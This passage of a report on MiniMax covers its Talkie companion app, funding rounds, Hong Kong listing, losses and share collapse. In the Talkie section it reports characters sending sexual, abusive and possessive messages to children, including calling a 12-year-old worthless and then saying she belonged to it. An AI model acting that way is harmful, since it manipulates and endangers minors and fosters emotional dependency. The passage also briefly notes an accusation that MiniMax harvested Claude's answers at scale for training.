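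MiniMax launched Talkie abroad that June and Xingye in China in September. Mozilla's *Talkie Soulful AI* (2024), a privacy review from the foundation behind Firefox, reported "pretty sketchy content" and advised against trusting the app with personal information. Chen reports in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* that Talkie later temporarily disappeared from Apple's US store for unspecified "technical reasons".

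In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, and Australia's ABC News reported that Talkie characters had sent sexual and abusive messages to children. 雷科技's *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026) retells one case, in which a 12-year-old girl asked a character called Max for the nastiest things it could say. It called her worthless. When she said it had made her cry, it apologised, told her she was beautiful and said she belonged to it. In another case, a mother found that her 13-year-old daughter was doing sexual role-play every day. When she took the phone away, the girl said the app felt like her only emotional support.

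Apple removed Talkie from its store worldwide, citing sexual content. The app and its website also became unavailable in the UK and Australia. MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

These are parents' accounts, so they can't show how common such conversations were, but many children could have had them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that about 3% of children aged 8 to 14 in the UK had visited Talkie in a single month, according to 雷科技. Both big app stores rated it 18+, but the app's own minimum age was 14 or 16, depending on the country, and users reported their ages themselves.

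Talkie's rules banned explicit sexual content and forbade characters to harass or humiliate minors, but some of the app's features made these rules hard to enforce. The Australian online-safety regulator eSafety warned in its guide to the app that anyone could create a character, and the Melbourne newspaper the Herald Sun reported that suggested replies steered users towards flirtation. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that company documents put average use of Talkie and Xingye at more than 70 minutes a day.

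Many adults evidently valued these companions. Users who had grown attached to their characters protested when China banned intimate AI relationships for minors in July 2026 and ordered companies to limit emotional dependency. But Yan had named children among the people AGI must serve, and a company that deals with children directly also has to protect them. Qualities such as warmth, memory and apparent need make a companion seem like a person, but they also make a cruel or possessive one more harmful.

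### What the founders said about safety

Safety is not among the three first-day principles. Yan's remarks about children and the elderly are about whom AGI should be useful to, and his remarks about ownership are about who controls it. He has also said that strong models frighten the people who make them. This shows that he has thought about the danger, but it does not commit the company to any action.

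Yan does not mention a written safety commitment from 2021 or 2022 in his Global Times interview or in 字母榜's account of the podcast, and neither does Xue in the Shanghai talk. The company may have had internal rules, and few startups with about ten researchers publish a safety policy. If it wrote one, it has not made it part of its founding story. Releasing open weights has made the question more pressing, because Apple could remove Talkie from its store in a day, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

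## How MiniMax came to be called an "AI tiger"

Journalists and investors use the name "AI tiger" for a few Chinese startups that train foundation models. It copies the "Four Asian Tigers", the fast-growing economies of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. When Yan worked at SenseTime, the Chinese press had a similar name for it and three other computer-vision companies, the "four little dragons" of AI.

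### Who was on the list

It is unclear who used the name first. By the spring of 2024, newspapers were writing about four tigers: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Baichuan. 01.AI and StepFun soon joined them, and the usual Chinese phrase became 大模型六小虎, "six little tigers of large models".

All six startups trained their own models, and by early 2024 investors had valued each at more than $1 billion. Alibaba and Tencent had invested in several of them. MiniMax's valuation passed $1 billion in May 2023, well before the label was common.

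DeepSeek was never on the list of tigers. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for its research, so the press had no venture-capital rounds to report. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model cheap enough to start a price war in China, and in January 2025 its R1 reasoning model became famous worldwide. By then, a list of the most capable Chinese developers would have had to include DeepSeek.

A company had to train a model to be called a tiger, but venture funding set the six apart from DeepSeek. Obscurity doesn't explain why DeepSeek was left out, because StepFun was also obscure when the lists took shape, having barely introduced itself to the public in early 2024, and it was still included.

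### Five funding rounds

After the angel and pre-A rounds, MiniMax sold shares to private investors five more times.

| Last agreement | Raised | Post-money valuation | Price per share | MiniMax's main reasons for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $257.0m | $1,157.0m | $6.91 | First customer for access to its models; abab 5.5 text model |
| July 2023 | $50.0m | $1,600.0m | $8.81 | Launch of Talkie |
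| March 2024 | $654.0m | $2,554.0m | $10.46 | Launch of Xingye; a speech model; abab 6 |
| December 2024 | $123.5m | $3,123.5m | $12.28 | Hailuo AI video app; a music model; 10 million monthly users |
| August 2025 | $390.4m | $4,240.4m | $15.14 | M1 reasoning model; new video and speech models; an agent app |

MiniMax gives weak reasons for the two 2023 increases. It dates both its first customer and abab 5.5 to May 2023, but the last investor in the first of that year's rounds signed on 4 May, so some investors probably committed before either event. The company does not mention the release of ChatGPT, which came between that round and the previous one and made investors want to back companies like it. Talkie was at most five weeks old when the July round closed at a 27% higher price. Talkie and Xingye together earned $758,000 in all of 2023.

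Later investors had more evidence to judge the company by. MiniMax reported that its average monthly users rose from 3.1 million in 2023 to 19.1 million in 2024, and its revenue from $3.5 million to $30.5 million. Nearly half of the 2024 revenue came from advertising in the companion apps. The December 2024 valuation was still about a hundred times that year's revenue, so investors were mostly paying for potential growth.

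#### Who put in the money

The share counts can be used to estimate some of what individual investors paid. Alibaba's 38.2 million shares would have cost almost exactly $400 million at the March 2024 price. A $400 million investment in a company worth $2,554 million buys 15.66%, the stake Alibaba held that summer. Alibaba therefore almost certainly supplied about three-fifths of the largest round.

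The same method suggests that Tencent invested $50 million in the spring of 2023. Among the other investors, HongShan, formerly Sequoia Capital's Chinese arm, held 3.8% of MiniMax in December 2025, Shunwei held 1.8%, and Pacific Century, the Hong Kong group led by Richard Li, held 1.3%.

#### Why the valuation grew faster than the shares

MiniMax's valuation rose about 21-fold between the angel round and August 2025, but the price of a share rose only ninefold. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and both had grown:

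angel round: $1.69 × 118 million shares = $200 million

August 2025: $15.14 × 280 million shares = $4,240 million

Nearly all the extra shares went to investors in the later rounds, so an angel investor who put in $1 million had shares worth about $9 million four years later, rather than $21 million. The rest of the increase in valuation was largely new money that other investors had put in.

### The Hong Kong listing

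MiniMax sold shares to the public at HK$165 (about $21) each, and they began trading on 9 January 2026. They closed that day at HK$345, up 109%, which valued the company at HK$106.7 billion ($13.7 billion), according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026).

Zhipu had listed in Hong Kong the day before, so MiniMax was the second tiger to go public. Yicai Global called MiniMax the fastest AI company to do so, and it was faster than Zhipu and SenseTime. MiniMax took four and a half years from its founding by the longest count, while Zhipu, founded in 2019, took about six and a half and SenseTime took seven. But "AI company" is a loose term, so there is probably a faster one.

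A rule change also helped. MiniMax could not meet the exchange's ordinary financial tests and listed under Chapter 18C, a route Hong Kong opened in 2023 for specialist technology companies. Under that chapter, a company counts as "commercial" once its annual revenue reaches HK$250 million, about $32 million. MiniMax fell just short of this in 2024 and passed it in 2025. This route did not exist when SenseTime listed in 2021, so the comparison of speeds is not quite fair to SenseTime.

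### Revenue and losses

In its annual report for 2025, MiniMax recorded a loss of $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million. Most of that loss was not money the company had spent.

| 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 79.0 |
| Other income | 40.4 |
| Cost of providing its services | −59.0 |
| Research and development | −252.8 |
| Selling and distribution | −51.9 |
| Administration | −36.8 |
| Interest and small write-downs | −0.7 |
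| **Loss before changes in the value of investors' holdings** | **−281.8** |
| Changes in the value of investors' holdings, mainly preferred shares | −1,589.9 |
| **Official loss** | **−1,871.6** |

As in 2022, the paper loss came from the rising value of the preferred shares. These became ordinary shares at the listing, so they no longer cause such losses. MiniMax's adjusted loss, which excludes the paper loss, share-based pay and listing expenses, was $250.9 million.

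The adjusted loss was still more than three times revenue, but it had hardly grown from $244.2 million in 2024, while revenue had more than doubled. One reason was that MiniMax cut selling costs from $87.0 million to $51.9 million. Most of the "other income" was returns on investors' money that the company had not yet spent. At the end of 2025, it had $1.05 billion in cash and similar assets, enough to cover about four more years of adjusted losses at that year's rate.

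In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled from a year earlier, but its adjusted loss for those six months was larger than for all of 2025.

### Two accusations of copying

In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in the United States, alleging that Hailuo AI copied their characters without permission. The app brought in almost a third of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of that year, so losing the case could be costly. MiniMax nevertheless reported that it had no material contingent liabilities (possible debts that depend on events such as a court ruling) at the end of 2025.

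In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. If the accusation is right, MiniMax's costs are low partly because it used research that Anthropic paid for, though that would not explain why its models cost so little to run.

### From HK$1,330 to HK$87

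The shares reached HK$1,330 in March 2026, eight times the offer price. The company was then worth more than HK$400 billion, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026). That was about 650 times its 2025 revenue, a valuation that made sense only if almost everything went well.

The shares began to fall steeply after MiniMax released its M3 model on 1 June. The company halved M3's price the same month, and the shares dropped again. In July it raised about $2 billion, more than in its seven private rounds combined. It has also been planning a listing in mainland China. The shares fell below the offer price on 22 October and closed at a record low of HK$87.40 on 25 November, down 93% from the peak, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*.

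A share then cost about $11, less than private investors had paid in either of the last two rounds. Based on roughly the October share count, the company was worth about $4.0 billion, slightly less than in August 2025. It had lost all the value it had gained on the stock market, and the July money as well. Investors from the first two rounds were still well ahead if they had kept their shares.

#### Why the shares fell

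证券时报 lists several causes for the fall in MiniMax's share price: the end of restrictions that had stopped early shareholders from selling, wider losses, stronger competition and a shortage of computing power. 凤凰AI研究院's *MiniMax，回吐上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) puts more weight on price competition, even though low cost was MiniMax's main selling point. Chinese rivals kept releasing cheap models, OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices sharply abroad, and a new MiniMax model on 19 October did not impress investors.

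Yan blamed the way he had organised the company. At an event for business partners on 6 December, he said M3 had disappointed because only one department was working on large models, according to 第一财经's *闫俊杰谈MiniMax上市后表现* (2026). "Since we are a large-model company," he said, the whole company should have been working on them. This is a surprising admission from a founder who says he put technology first from day one. The company's structure may well explain M3's weaknesses, but Zhipu's shares also fell 85% from their June peak, so much of the decline was industry-wide.

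#### M4 and the "infrastructure company"

MiniMax released its next model, M4, on 3 December. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3, and uses 66 billion of them at a time. The shares rose nearly 48% during trading the next day but closed up about 17%, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026).

The shares had already jumped 19% on rumours of the release. Before M4 was announced, 李澤銘, investment director of Blue Water Capital, told the Hong Kong financial channel Now財經台 that traders who had bet against the shares were probably buying them back to take their profits. He saw no clear improvement in the underlying business.

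Yan called M4 probably the best model in China but said MiniMax had given it only 50 points internally. The company plans to publish the weights within weeks, after its own staff and outsiders test the model for safety. These tests are a more concrete safety step than anything in the company's founding story, though their value depends on what the testers look for and whether a bad result would stop the release.

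At the same event, Yan said MiniMax had grown beyond a large-model company into an "AI-native infrastructure company", as 东方财富网's *闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司* (2026) reports. By infrastructure he means clusters that combine different kinds of chip, fast storage, and "sandboxes", isolated computers where AI agents can run programs safely. He also repeated his argument that efficiency helps a company improve its models.

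The new description has some basis. M4 runs on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, which matters because a Chinese company cannot count on buying the best American ones. In tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, a Huawei chip running M4 produced three times as much text as an Nvidia GB300 running Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at the same speed for each user, even though the Huawei chip has only 13% of the GB300's computing power and half its memory. But the two chips were also running different models, and much of the gain probably came from M4's design, which needs less memory for each piece of text.

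The description is also the company's third in about a year. MiniMax called itself a "global AI foundation model company" in its listing document, and said in its 2025 annual report that it planned to become a "platform company for the AI era". Training models is central to all three descriptions, so the revisions look more like a search for a story that investors will accept than a change of business.

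### How the other tigers fared

By October 2024 the press was reporting that two of the six had given up pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from broad data. 01.AI turned to business software built largely on other companies' models, and Baichuan focused on medicine. Both were still called tigers, another sign that the label did not closely match capability.

Moonshot and StepFun were still training their own models and still private when MiniMax listed. Moonshot had just raised $500 million and said it was in no hurry to go public. By staying private, it avoided a year in which investors first overpaid for its rivals' shares and then lost faith in them. Its model was still strong enough for SemiAnalysis to judge M4 against it.

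MiniMax has therefore done better than 01.AI and Baichuan at what all six set out to do. Zhipu is the closest comparison, since it listed within a day of MiniMax and its shares fell almost as far from their peak. But on the October day when MiniMax fell below its offer price, Zhipu's lowest price was HK$447, nearly four times its own offer price of HK$116.20.
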